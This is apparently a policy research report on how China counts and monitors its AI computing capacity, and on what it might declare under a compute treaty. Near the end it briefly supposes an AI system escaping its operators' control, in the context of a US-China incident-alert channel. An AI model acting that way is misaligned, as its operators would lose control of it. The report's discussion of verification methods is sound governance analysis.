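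By September the ministry was claiming that the platform had achieved unified monitoring of the whole country, according to CCTV News's *China Achieves Integrated Monitoring of Computing Power* (2026). Reports from the same conference also described the problems that the platform was supposed to solve. These included slow monitoring and unclear figures for total resources, according to Zhou (2026), writing for Xinhua. Economic Information Daily's *National Computing Power Monitoring Takes Effect* (2026) also mentioned the unclear figures. This admission means that Chinese officials themselves doubted how complete their earlier counts were.

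The claim of success may be premature. He Baohong, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, said the platform had "promoted" the connection of all 31 provinces. He did not say that all of them had finished connecting. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that the first ten did so in August 2025. In November 2026, *Mainland Pushes Data Centre Construction and Seeks Computing Power in Europe*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, still described ten as connected and the rest as on the way, though it may have repeated an old figure. Even so, the September announcement is better evidence that China has built a monitoring system than that every province is sending it data.

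Automated data collection should make the figures more current and harder to falsify, so it helps mainly with correctness. It helps less with completeness, because the system can't detect centres that aren't connected to it.

### Total, connected and assignable capacity

The planning agency and the National Data Administration are building the national computing power network, which has its own monitoring and scheduling platform, separate from the ministry's China Compute Platform. The ministry claimed nationwide monitoring for the China Compute Platform, but the figures below for connected and assignable capacity come from the network's platform.

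Global Times (2026) reported that at the end of 2025 the network's platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities and could assign work to 110,000 PFLOPS of capacity. That was about 7 per cent of the national total for intelligent computing. The platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS by the end of March 2026, according to CGTN (2026), China's international broadcaster. By late August it was monitoring 1.45 million PFLOPS, according to Yicai's *More Than 20 Computing Power Schedulers Join National Platform* (2026). The table shows these figures beside the national totals, including the June total from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS.

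| Date | Total intelligent computing capacity (PFLOPS) | Connected to the network's platform (PFLOPS) | Assignable by the platform (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590,000 | Not given | 110,000 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,880,000 | 1,370,000 | Not given |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Late August 2026 | Not given | 1,450,000 | Not given |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592,000 | Not given | Not given |

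The connected share has fallen from 73 per cent in March, even though connected capacity has grown. The capacity connected in August was 66 per cent of June's total capacity, but the total kept rising over the summer, so the share in late August was probably closer to 60 per cent. Official descriptions from that month are roughly consistent with this. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) put the share at about 70 per cent, and HK01's *China's First All-Domestic 100,000-Card AI Supercluster Enters Use*, relaying state television, put it at over 60 per cent. HK01 also said the platform was still in trial operation.

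Officials do not seem to have updated the figure for assignable capacity since the end of 2025. The capacity itself may well have risen, because more than 20 organisations that schedule computing work for customers joined the platform in August.

China also publishes a total for all types of computing. *China's Total Computing Power Ranks Second in the World* (Wu and Liu, 2026) gives this as 3.1 million PFLOPS in November 2026. Intelligent computing would make up about 84 per cent of that if officials measured both totals at the same precision and on similar dates. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because officials released the larger figure without a breakdown.

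### How far to trust the totals

The published growth rates provide a rough check on the totals. If capacity grew by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026, it was about 1.05 million PFLOPS in September 2025. The total for the end of 2025 is 1.59 million, so capacity would have risen by about 50 per cent in three months, and then by only 16 to 19 per cent in each of the next three quarters.

Companies may have installed that many machines in late 2025. Officials may also have found machines that they had missed before the census, or the National Data Administration, which published the figure for the end of 2025, may count differently from the ministry. In either of the last two cases, part of the increase in the totals would come from changes in counting rather than new machines.

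Commercial estimates fall in the same range. The market research company IDC and the Chinese technology firm Inspur projected that China would have 2.58 million PFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity in 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Their growth rate implies about 1.37 million for 2025, 14 per cent below the official total. This is some evidence that the official totals are not wildly wrong, though IDC and Inspur may have used official data in their estimates.

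Officials also have a reason to prefer high numbers. The ministry has set a target of 9.8 million PFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026), and every machine that a province reports counts towards it. China's domestic totals may therefore be too high, even if it would hide capacity from a treaty body.

The totals cover rated capacity, not use, but the ministry put the overall utilisation rate of computing facilities at 71.4 per cent in mid-2026. It is unclear whether that means the share of racks with equipment in them, which the census asked about, or how heavily the chips were used. Under the first definition, a full rack of idle chips counts as fully used.

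### What the unconnected capacity may contain

In March, about 510,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity was not connected to the network's platform. By August, at least 735,000 PFLOPS was unconnected, assuming total capacity was no lower than in June.

Much of the unconnected capacity is probably new. The national total rose by 305,000 PFLOPS between March and June, while connected capacity rose by only 80,000 between March and August. Some centres may lack the equipment or software to connect. In April 2026 Chinese experts were still drafting national standards for the network, including guidelines for the platform and requirements for its monitoring interface, according to SESEC's *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026). Another part probably belongs to private companies that use their clusters for their own models. The gap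 would also include any classified sites that officials count in the national total but keep off the platform.

However, the gap does not measure military compute. The armed forces may never have reported a secret cluster to the civil agencies that compile the total, in which case it would be missing from both figures and would not appear in the gap. The gap also grew by about 225,000 PFLOPS in five months, which could simply mean that companies installed machines faster than officials connected them. Connected commercial centres may also do some work for the army, and the gap would exclude that work.

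A missing cluster would not stand out in the total either. If China left out 10,000 chips rated at 1 PFLOPS each, the September figure would fall by only 0.4 per cent.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

Officials do not publish the totals by company, but they probably count most of the large clusters that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent run in China. The registration order covers any centre above the threshold, and Shanghai's notice does not exempt centres that a company keeps for its own use. The census went to cloud companies, and all three firms have cloud businesses. The January 2026 monitoring order covers key computing firms, which would include all three, although press accounts do not name any firms.

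The government's total was higher than the commercial estimate, which also suggests that officials count these clusters. Such estimates normally include chips sold to the biggest technology firms, so a government total that left those firms out should have been much lower than the estimate.

Chinese technology firms' clusters may be counted without being connected to a platform. China's 2025 *Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection* aims to link the "public" computing resources of leading firms by 2026 and nearly all such resources nationwide by 2028. The plan does not define "public", but it contains rules for pricing and trading, so the term appears to mean capacity that outside customers can use. Servers that Alibaba rents out would then qualify, but a cluster that ByteDance reserves for training its own models might not.

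Later documents keep the same limit to public compute. Li (2026), in the newspaper Securities Daily, quotes a February 2026 notice on the scheme's regional and industry hubs, which the ministry also wants so that public resources are used more efficiently. Shanghai's *Notice on Building Industry Nodes for Computing Power Interconnection* (2026) requires each hub to obtain a unique code from a national registry. Under the action plan, such codes record a computing resource's owner, location, type and specifications. A register of these codes would contain much of what a treaty body might ask for, but only for public compute.

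Companies apply to have their computing capacity scheduled. Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration (2026) invited suppliers to offer their machines to the city's platforms. Suppliers had to report the type and amount of their capacity and promise a stable service, normally for at least a year. A company with spare machines might welcome the customers, but one that needs every chip for its own models has little reason to apply. This helps explain why the network's platform could assign so little of the capacity it monitored.

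Foreign companies in China may face similar requirements. SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, expects European firms will have to comply with the network's specifications, including those for monitoring interfaces. If so, China would have data on the foreign-owned data centres it would declare under the civil-military rule.

China's domestic count leaves out chips that Chinese companies use abroad. In July the White House accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI of remotely using advanced Nvidia chips in an East Asian country. In November United Daily News, citing the American broadcaster CNBC, reported that the company was trying to gain access to such chips in European data centres. A declaration of machines on Chinese territory would also omit these chips, even if no one concealed them.

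### Energy inspections and published site names

Chinese officials already visit data centres, mainly to check how much energy they use. The ministry's 2026 inspection plan includes computing facilities alongside steelworks and oil refineries, and is meant to cover all the relevant companies by the end of 2027, according to China Electronics News (2026). Shanghai's *Notice on Industrial Energy Conservation Inspection for 2025* (2025) combines written checks with site visits. The following year's edition (2026) applies energy limits to facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 megawatts.

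These inspections could help the state find unregistered clusters, because large clusters use a lot of electricity. But inspectors work from a list of known companies, and they measure efficiency rather than count chips.

Shanghai's published *List of Units for Energy Conservation Inspection in Key Industries* (2026) names at least a dozen computing facilities by company and site, including an AI computing centre owned by Tencent. Companies also publicise their own projects. In August 2026 the Chinese firm Envision announced that it had opened a large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. A foreign analyst could therefore draw up a partial list of China's civil sites without any declaration, but would find it much harder to learn how many chips each site has and who made them.

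The Chinese government has counted the largest sites but has not published a list of them. At the end of September 2026, China had 52 intelligent computing sites with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to Interfax's *China Intends to Quadruple AI Computing Performance by 2030*. These sites would matter most to an agreement like the one Baker and colleagues propose for very large uses of compute. So someone in the government probably has most of the list such an agreement would need, at least for civil sites.

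### The industry ministry's two roles

The ministry that registers computing capacity also runs China's chemical declarations, and a compute declaration could work much the same way and on a similar scale. China declared 1,390 chemical plants large enough to inspect in 2023, and the network's platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025.

The ministry has gained experience from its chemical work that a domestic census could not provide. Its staff have had to sort Chinese factories' products into categories that foreigners drew up and deal with hundreds of visits by international inspectors. They also handle the army's figures on its chemical laboratories.

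This experience may not pass easily between parts of the ministry, because one office handles the chemical treaty and another, the information and communications development department, speaks for the ministry on computing. The National Data Administration and the planning agency also have a say in computing. These agencies would have to agree on one set of figures before China could give them to anyone else, and their existing totals may not be consistent.

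Computing capacity also changes faster than a chemical plant does. China's total grew by 63 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. A yearly report on past computing activity, modelled on the chemical treaty's, would be badly out of date by the time foreign governments read it. A compute treaty would probably need more frequent reports or the kind of automated data that China is now collecting for itself.

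The larger difference is legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention specifies which facts about a factory China must send abroad, but no treaty does so for data centres. In Shanghai, the companies that supplied the census data are also under orders not to share it.

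## What is known about China's military and strategically sensitive computing?

The official totals come from civil agencies, so they may omit some of the machines that foreign governments most want to know about. These include computers that belong to the armed forces, civil supercomputers whose operators stopped publishing their speeds, and commercial clusters that run on export-controlled American chips.

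Under the civil-military rule, China would withhold the army's computers and declare the civil supercomputers and commercial clusters. Under the sensitivity rule, it would also withhold many of the civil computers. Under the obligation rule, it would declare any computers covered by a binding treaty with inspections. The first two rules both predict secrecy about the army's computers, so China's reporting of civil computers is the better test of which of the two it follows.

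### What the armed forces buy

Chinese military units advertise many of their purchases online, and these notices are the main public source on their computing. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a firm that sells data on Chinese companies, summarises a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. The study found that over 540 named a specific AI chip, and 177 named the A100, an Nvidia chip that the United States barred from China in October 2022. The buyers came from every major branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In January 2024 a unit of its Cyberspace Force wanted servers with A100-class chips that could run a password-cracking program.

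The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 nodes, or linked servers, for about 396 million yuan ($55 million). The buyer was the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2015, so American firms need a licence to supply it. If each node held eight AI chips, as many servers do, the cluster would have about 3,800 chips. Baker and colleagues' scheme would probably cover a cluster of that size, but it is much smaller than any of the 52 Chinese sites with more than 10,000 chips.

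WireScreen's headline says the PLA "has been acquiring" these chips, but, as The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out, the records do not show whether restricted chips ever reached the military. A tender is only a request, and an award shows who won the contract but not what they delivered. Nvidia told the magazine that it was "silly" to suggest the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China has enough domestic chips for all its military needs. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, and "a few dozen" is hard to reconcile with a 474-node cluster if that cluster runs on Nvidia chips.

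Most of the AI purchases that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertises are small. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 awards that gave a price came to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. That total covers everything from language models to self-driving vehicles, so only part of it can have paid for chips. CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"* describes thousands of requests from the same two years, most of them with small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. CSET takes this to mean the PLA is experimenting.

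CSET researchers also found hundreds of requests for American hardware between 2023 and 2026, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In May 2025, for example, a military research laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess from their data how widely the PLA uses American chips.

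Records of Nvidia chips also do not cover the PLA's Chinese hardware. In a report carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters found that PLA-affiliated organisations were seeking and using Huawei chips. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, claims that the PLA is shifting to domestic chips, but Reuters could not confirm this. China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military uses of AI.

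There is no credible public total for China's military compute. Adding up procurement records would not produce one, because some tenders fail, some units advertise more than once, and old machines go out of service. The records also leave out classified purchases, which matters most for weapons laboratories because they have the strongest reasons to buy in secret. The New York Times reported that units that simulate nuclear explosions were among those that sought Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*, but how much computing those units have is unknown.

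CSET was struck by how openly the army describes sensitive needs in these notices, and thinks the army does so to attract commercial suppliers. The army is therefore willing to publish individual requests when it benefits. It has not published an inventory, and the secrecy law's rule on combined data gives officials a reason not to.

### Computing the armed forces do not own

The military can also use other organisations' computers. WireScreen found that its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a commercial company, a contract worth 20 million yuan for time on AI chips. If one chip costs 10 yuan an hour, that would pay for 2 million hours, or about 230 chips running for a year. The chips stay in a civil data centre, and the military sends its work to them. According to McFaul and Bresnick, another unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer in July 2024, equivalent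 to running about 1,100 processor cores for a year.

American officials and researchers usually discuss such arrangements as military-civil fusion. Hu Jintao, then China's president, introduced the strategy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence policy. It aims to let the armed forces draw on civil technology and to open defence contracts to more competition. McFaul and colleagues note that Beijing now uses the term less often in public, for unclear reasons, though its goals for reforming the defence sector have not changed.

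Their contract data provide some evidence, but not much, that military-civil fusion has brought in companies from outside the state sector. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two AI-related contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were state-owned firms or research institutions tied to the defence sector. The researchers say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion is why the newer companies took part, and some of those companies probably have unreported state links.

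The army can benefit from a civil cluster without renting any of it. McFaul and Bresnick found military units asking for systems built on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, including one system to control a group of uncrewed vehicles. The companies train the models on their own machines, and a military unit needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train it. In its latest annual report on China's military, the Pentagon also credits recent progress on language models to China's "commercial and academic AI sectors", as DefenseScoop (2025) reported. The army may therefore not need a very large training cluster of its own, so a small declared total for military computing would be weak evidence of concealment.

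Chinese officials have long objected to how the United States describes military-civil fusion. They say that cooperation between civil and defence industries is normal and that the United States does the same. This is a fair answer to the charge that China is doing something unusual, since the American armed forces also rent commercial cloud computing. But a list of who owns which machines would still reveal little about military use in either country.

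Chinese writers also sometimes discuss civil and military computing together. In October 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article by the network engineer Liu Yunjie, which Ginger River Review translated. Liu called computing power "a matter of national security" and warned that a shortage would hold back AI companies, manufacturers and national defence. He was arguing for a better network between civil computing centres. If officials share his view, they could regard the total capacity of those centres as strategic information.

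### The supercomputers that left the rankings

Supercomputers are the closest precedent within computing, because Chinese centres publicly reported the speeds of theirs for years. A group of specialists has published the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, twice a year since 1993. To get a machine listed, its operator runs Linpack, a standard test of how fast it solves a large set of equations, and submits the result. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, so its scores are not comparable with China's 16-bit totals for AI computing.

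Chinese operators used to be keen to take part in the TOP500 list of supercomputers. China first reached the top of the list in 2010, and its Sunway TaihuLight led in 2017 at 93 PFLOPS. In the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*, Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, called a place in the top ten "a trophy a country had to boast about".

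Chinese centres later stopped submitting their fastest machines, but sources disagree about when. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017, and a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026) gives 2023. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives around 2021, after the United States added the supercomputer maker Sugon and the centre in Wuxi that runs the Sunway machines to the Entity List. The 2021 date fits best, because China still held first place in 2017, and by 2022 a Chinese scientist was saying that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States, according to South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

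The withdrawal followed American sanctions, but not immediately. The National University of Defense Technology had been on the Entity List for about two years when China led the ranking in 2017. The later additions to the list may have convinced officials that publicity was hurting them.

Dongarra says Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit results, which suggests officials, rather than individual centres, made the decision. Most outside experts think China wanted to avoid provoking further sanctions. The Chinese government does not seem to have given a reason, so this is an inference, though Dongarra and the unnamed scientist both support it.

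At least two of the missing machines are exascale, meaning they can do more than 1,000 PFLOPS. OceanLight, in the Sunway series, has a sustained speed of about 1,050 PFLOPS, and Tianhe-3 about 1,300, according to outside estimates in Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*. OceanLight was probably the world's first exascale machine when it started up in 2021, so it is unlikely to have been left off the list for poor performance. Dongarra also mentioned a third machine in 2023 that had apparently begun running, according to Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online*.

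China did not hide that these machines existed. State media reported three exascale prototypes in 2018, and Chinese scientists described work on OceanLight and Tianhe-3 in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an international supercomputing award. But the operators withheld the official speed test results, which would have let foreigners compare the machines with their own.

China's exascale supercomputers were also left off the country's own rankings. A Chinese computing society publishes a yearly list of the country's 100 fastest supercomputers. In 2024, their combined speed was 1,406 PFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*, well below the estimated 2,350 PFLOPS of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 together. The list identified the builder of some machines only as "Server Provider". The top machine in 2025 ran at about 490 PFLOPS, judging by a comparison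 in Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026), so the exascale machines were still missing.

China returned to the top of the world ranking in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that reached 2,198 PFLOPS. It kept first place in November, when TOP500 (2026) noted that "no other big system from China was reported". China had 18 machines on that list, the seventh most, and the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). An earlier edition included 134 Chinese machines. So far China has reported one very fast machine but has not resumed reporting on its earlier scale.

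This episode counts against the civil-military rule, because national supercomputing centres do a great deal of ordinary science, yet their speeds stayed out of the rankings for years. The rule might still explain Tianhe-3, which is arguably partly military because the National University of Defense Technology built it. OceanLight is harder to explain, although Washington has sanctioned its centre too. The sensitivity rule fits better. As with civil plutonium, China published a voluntary figure for years and stopped when the figure could be used against it, though here the danger was losing access to foreign parts rather than revealing how many weapons it could make.

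The TOP500 is still only a loose guide to how China would behave under a treaty. It is a private ranking, and operators have no legal duty to submit their machines. It also misses most AI computing in both China and the United States, so a Chinese AI company that stays off the list is doing what its American competitors do. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if the largest cloud companies submitted their machines.

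### Clusters built on restricted chips

A foreign partner's records sometimes gave China a reason to declare under the treaties, but a foreign connection is a reason not to declare AI chips that the United States has restricted, because the foreign government might punish the owner or cut off its suppliers.

The most widely cited estimate, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, is that smugglers brought around 140,000 American-made chips into China in 2024. The Wire China says these chips provided as much as 40 per cent of the compute used to train AI models. If each chip had a rated speed of 1 PFLOPS, the 140,000 would have amounted to about 9 per cent of China's intelligent computing capacity at the end of 2025. No comparable public estimate exists for 2025 or 2026, though CSET still described the smuggling as "large-scale" in September 2026.

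According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Pentagon's 2025 report says smuggling networks have likely allowed DeepSeek and Huawei to obtain American chips for projects of possible military significance. The wording is cautious, and a company might want to hide where its chips came from even if the project were civilian.

Some buyers make little effort to hide their purchases. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington research organisation, uses procurement contracts to show that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American chips, worth about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Tsinghua University, a leading civil university, awarded contracts for A100 and H100 chips between November 2025 and May 2026, according to WireScreen. These quantities are tiny compared with 140,000, and the owners of large clusters would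 have more to lose from publicity.

Some clusters of American chips in China are legal. Chinese companies bought some of the chips before the restrictions took effect, and in December 2025 the Trump administration began to allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a newer Nvidia chip. Companies have much less reason to hide these purchases from Washington, but they may have some reason to hide them from Beijing, which has issued guidance to limit Chinese AI companies' use of foreign chips.

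Under the civil-military rule, China would declare nearly all of these clusters, because their owners are mostly civil and the chips come from abroad. Under the sensitivity rule, it would declare the licensed chips more readily than the smuggled ones. No declaration exists to test these predictions, though officials' silence about the census figure for Chinese-made chips is a small hint. A company that fears sanctions might also give its own government a false figure, and China could then unknowingly file a wrong declaration.

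### The Sugon 8000

Chinese media have been much more open about a cluster that uses only domestic chips. Sugon, the sanctioned supercomputer maker, completed the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou on 10 July 2026. It has 100,000 Chinese AI cards, each a board that carries one or more chips. A Global Times (2026) report from inside the machine room gives the floor area (2,000 square metres), weight (1,500 tonnes), cooling method and connection to a national supercomputing network. The designer, Li Bin, told the newspaper that the machine could handle 5 to 10 per cent of China's current demand for running AI models. Construction of a second system of the same size has begun.

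LineShine received similar publicity. Its processors, network and operating system are all Chinese, so the United States has fewer imported parts to cut off. Addison Snell, a supercomputer industry analyst, told Reuters he was less surprised by LineShine's speed than by China's decision to submit it and seek recognition.

These two cases suggest that China publicises machines that show it can manage without American technology. This explanation is incomplete, because OceanLight reportedly uses Chinese-designed processors too, and China kept it off the list. Since 2021, officials may have become more confident that Chinese factories can make Chinese-designed chips. LineShine's developers reportedly used no public money, which may have made the machine easier to disclose. Sugon also has commercial reasons to advertise a product.

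Neither disclosure revealed much that a rival could use. LineShine is fast at scientific calculations, but it came fourth in a test closer to AI training, with less than half the score of El Capitan, the leading American machine. The Shenzhen centre has not named the company that designed its processors, and outsiders do not know which factory made them.

The published description of the Sugon 8000 gives the number of cards but not the type of chip or the total computing capacity. The cluster would have a capacity of 30,000 PFLOPS at 0.3 PFLOPS a card, or 100,000 PFLOPS at 1 PFLOPS a card, which is between about 1 and 4 per cent of the national total in September.

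## What would the record predict for an international compute declaration?

Published accounts of the Sugon 8000 give its weight but not its chip type or total capacity. An inspector would need to know both, and researchers who have designed checks for AI agreements propose that governments report much more.

### What governments would report

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, first describe how to verify where AI chips are. Each state would report its chips, and international inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay where they are. Governments could begin this immediately if they let inspectors in. A more advanced method would verify each chip's location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's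 secret key could fake the response.

Data centres would also keep a register of the jobs their chips run. Inspectors could check it by re-running parts of those jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, then add up the chip-hours the checked jobs account for. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If checked jobs account for 20 million, the other 1.6 million are enough for about 2 × 10^24 operations, at 1 PFLOPS a chip and 40 per cent utilisation. That is less than a tenth of what the whole cluster could do in that time, so its owner could not have hidden a full-sized training run.

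Baker and colleagues propose that developers report the models, data and code behind their large projects, preferably through technology that lets inspectors run agreed tests without copying anything. They describe six ways to check these reports. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Engineers have yet to build or properly test much of this equipment. The other three are whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which need less preparation. But a whistleblower scheme works only if enough people know about a violation and one of them is willing to report it. The staff of a secret military cluster would probably be few and carefully vetted, so whistleblower schemes may work worst at military sites.

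The summaries of the two papers give no separate rules for military data centres, although Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules that their methods could check. Neither approach could easily allow a military exemption, because inspectors could not establish that a state has no large stock of undeclared chips if it could lawfully leave a big military cluster off its list. A treaty could compromise by asking the armed forces to report their chips but not the jobs they run on them. The national chip count would then be complete, but the armed forces could still train any model.

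The treaty's threshold would also matter. If it covered only sites with more than 10,000 chips, China's civil list would have had 52 entries at the end of September 2026. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could link several groups of about 5,000 chips for one large training run, so inspectors may need to watch fairly small sites too.

### The American and Chinese talks

China and the United States began a dialogue on AI in September 2026. As far as is publicly known, they have not discussed declaring compute.

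On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American export controls on chips. Xinhua called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026).

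Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text called it AI and said "in November 2026". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

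On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, when the dialogue would take place. Mao suggested asking the department responsible, according to the financial news service Wallstreetcn. United Daily News later reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

Economic officials are running the dialogue. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the September talks, and their teams prepared the next round through the channel they use for trade. He Lifeng belongs to the State Council, so his side could probably get the civil ministries' computing figures but would have no authority over the army's.

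In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Unlike the testing rule that Baker and colleagues discuss, an exchange of advice needs no verification, because neither side has promised to run any tests.

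Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is a weaker commitment than the one to submit yearly biological reports, which at least have an agreed form and a deadline.

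Chinese officials talk more about who should govern AI than about how anyone would check compliance. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao about a declaration on AI by the United States and nine other countries. She said AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups over it, according to Yicai. She did not mention verification. China has objected to developing verification methods separately from specific treaties, so it would probably be slow to discuss methods for compute before a treaty was under negotiation. The American government does not seem to want such a treaty. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports.

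The incident channel is the closest thing to a declaration that the two governments have agreed to so far. Like China's agreement with Russia on missile launches, it would have each side report events rather than what it owns. An alert about an AI system that had escaped its operators' control might reveal which company ran it and perhaps where, but it would not reveal how many chips China has.

### What each rule predicts

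Suppose a form covers all five classes of compute in the table below and asks for each site's location and the number and type of its chips. Some clusters fit more than one class. For example, a private cluster with smuggled chips is listed under restricted foreign chips. "Binding" here means a treaty with inspectors.

| Class of compute | Kind of declaration | Civil-military rule | Obligation rule | Sensitivity rule | Where the rules differ |
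|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected to the national platform | Voluntary | Declare | Little or nothing | Total only, no chip types | All three differ |
| Connected to the national platform | Binding | Declare | Declare | Total only, no chip types | Sensitivity rule differs |
| Private commercial | Voluntary | Declare | Little or nothing | Withhold the largest clusters | All three differ |
| Private commercial | Binding | Declare | Declare | Withhold the largest clusters | Sensitivity rule differs |
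| Restricted foreign chips | Voluntary | Declare | Little or nothing | Withhold, except perhaps licensed chips | Civil-military rule differs |
| Restricted foreign chips | Binding | Declare | Declare | Withhold, except perhaps licensed chips | Sensitivity rule differs |
| Located abroad | Voluntary | Declare | Little or nothing | Withhold | Civil-military rule differs |
| Located abroad | Binding | Declare | Declare | Withhold | Sensitivity rule differs |
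| Military | Voluntary | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | No difference |
| Military | Binding | Withhold | Declare | Withhold | Obligation rule differs |

Only the obligation rule gives different predictions for voluntary and binding declarations. All three rules predict that China would leave its military clusters off a voluntary form, so it probably would, but the omission wouldn't show which rule is correct. Private clusters are a better test. If China voluntarily reported the chips at ByteDance's largest training site, that would be strong evidence for the civil-military rule.

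Under a binding treaty, the obligation rule and the civil-military rule predict the same declarations for all civil compute and differ only on military compute. A complete civil declaration would therefore be evidence against the sensitivity rule but would not help to choose between the other two.

China would probably declare more than "little or nothing" in a voluntary report. The obligation rule did not explain China's earlier voluntary reports well, and China would lose nothing by declaring the computing total it already publishes. The most likely declaration is a national total, perhaps with a list of showcase sites, but without chip types or details of the largest private clusters.

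China could also end a voluntary compute report in protest against American chip controls, as it left the UN arms register over Taiwan. Such a protest would have little to do with any of the three rules. In November China's commerce ministry said new American restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

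A deeper problem with the predictions for a binding treaty is that China would help write it. The obligation rule predicted the chemical cases well partly because China had joined a treaty whose duties it could accept. There is no publicly known case of a treaty requirement leading China to declare something it badly wanted to hide. If a compute treaty exempted military sites, the obligation and civil-military rules would make the same prediction, and a list without army clusters would be lawful. If the treaty copied voluntary-offer safeguards, China would choose which sites to list, and its nuclear record suggests it would leave out many civil ones as well.

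The obligation rule is therefore more useful for predicting whether China would keep a treaty than what the treaty would require. If China agreed to declare its military clusters to inspectors, the chemical record would be some reason to expect it to do so. But a large military cluster would be much more sensitive than anything in that record.

### How compute differs from a chemical plant

China could correctly declare AI chips at a civil data centre in March and move them to a military one in April. A chemical plant stays where it is, and a plant built for one product may be unsuitable for others, but AI chips sit in servers that workers can unplug. If a server holds eight chips and weighs 130 kilograms, 10,000 chips with their servers weigh about 160 tonnes, or eight or nine lorry loads. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into following chips than into searching for secret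 data centres.

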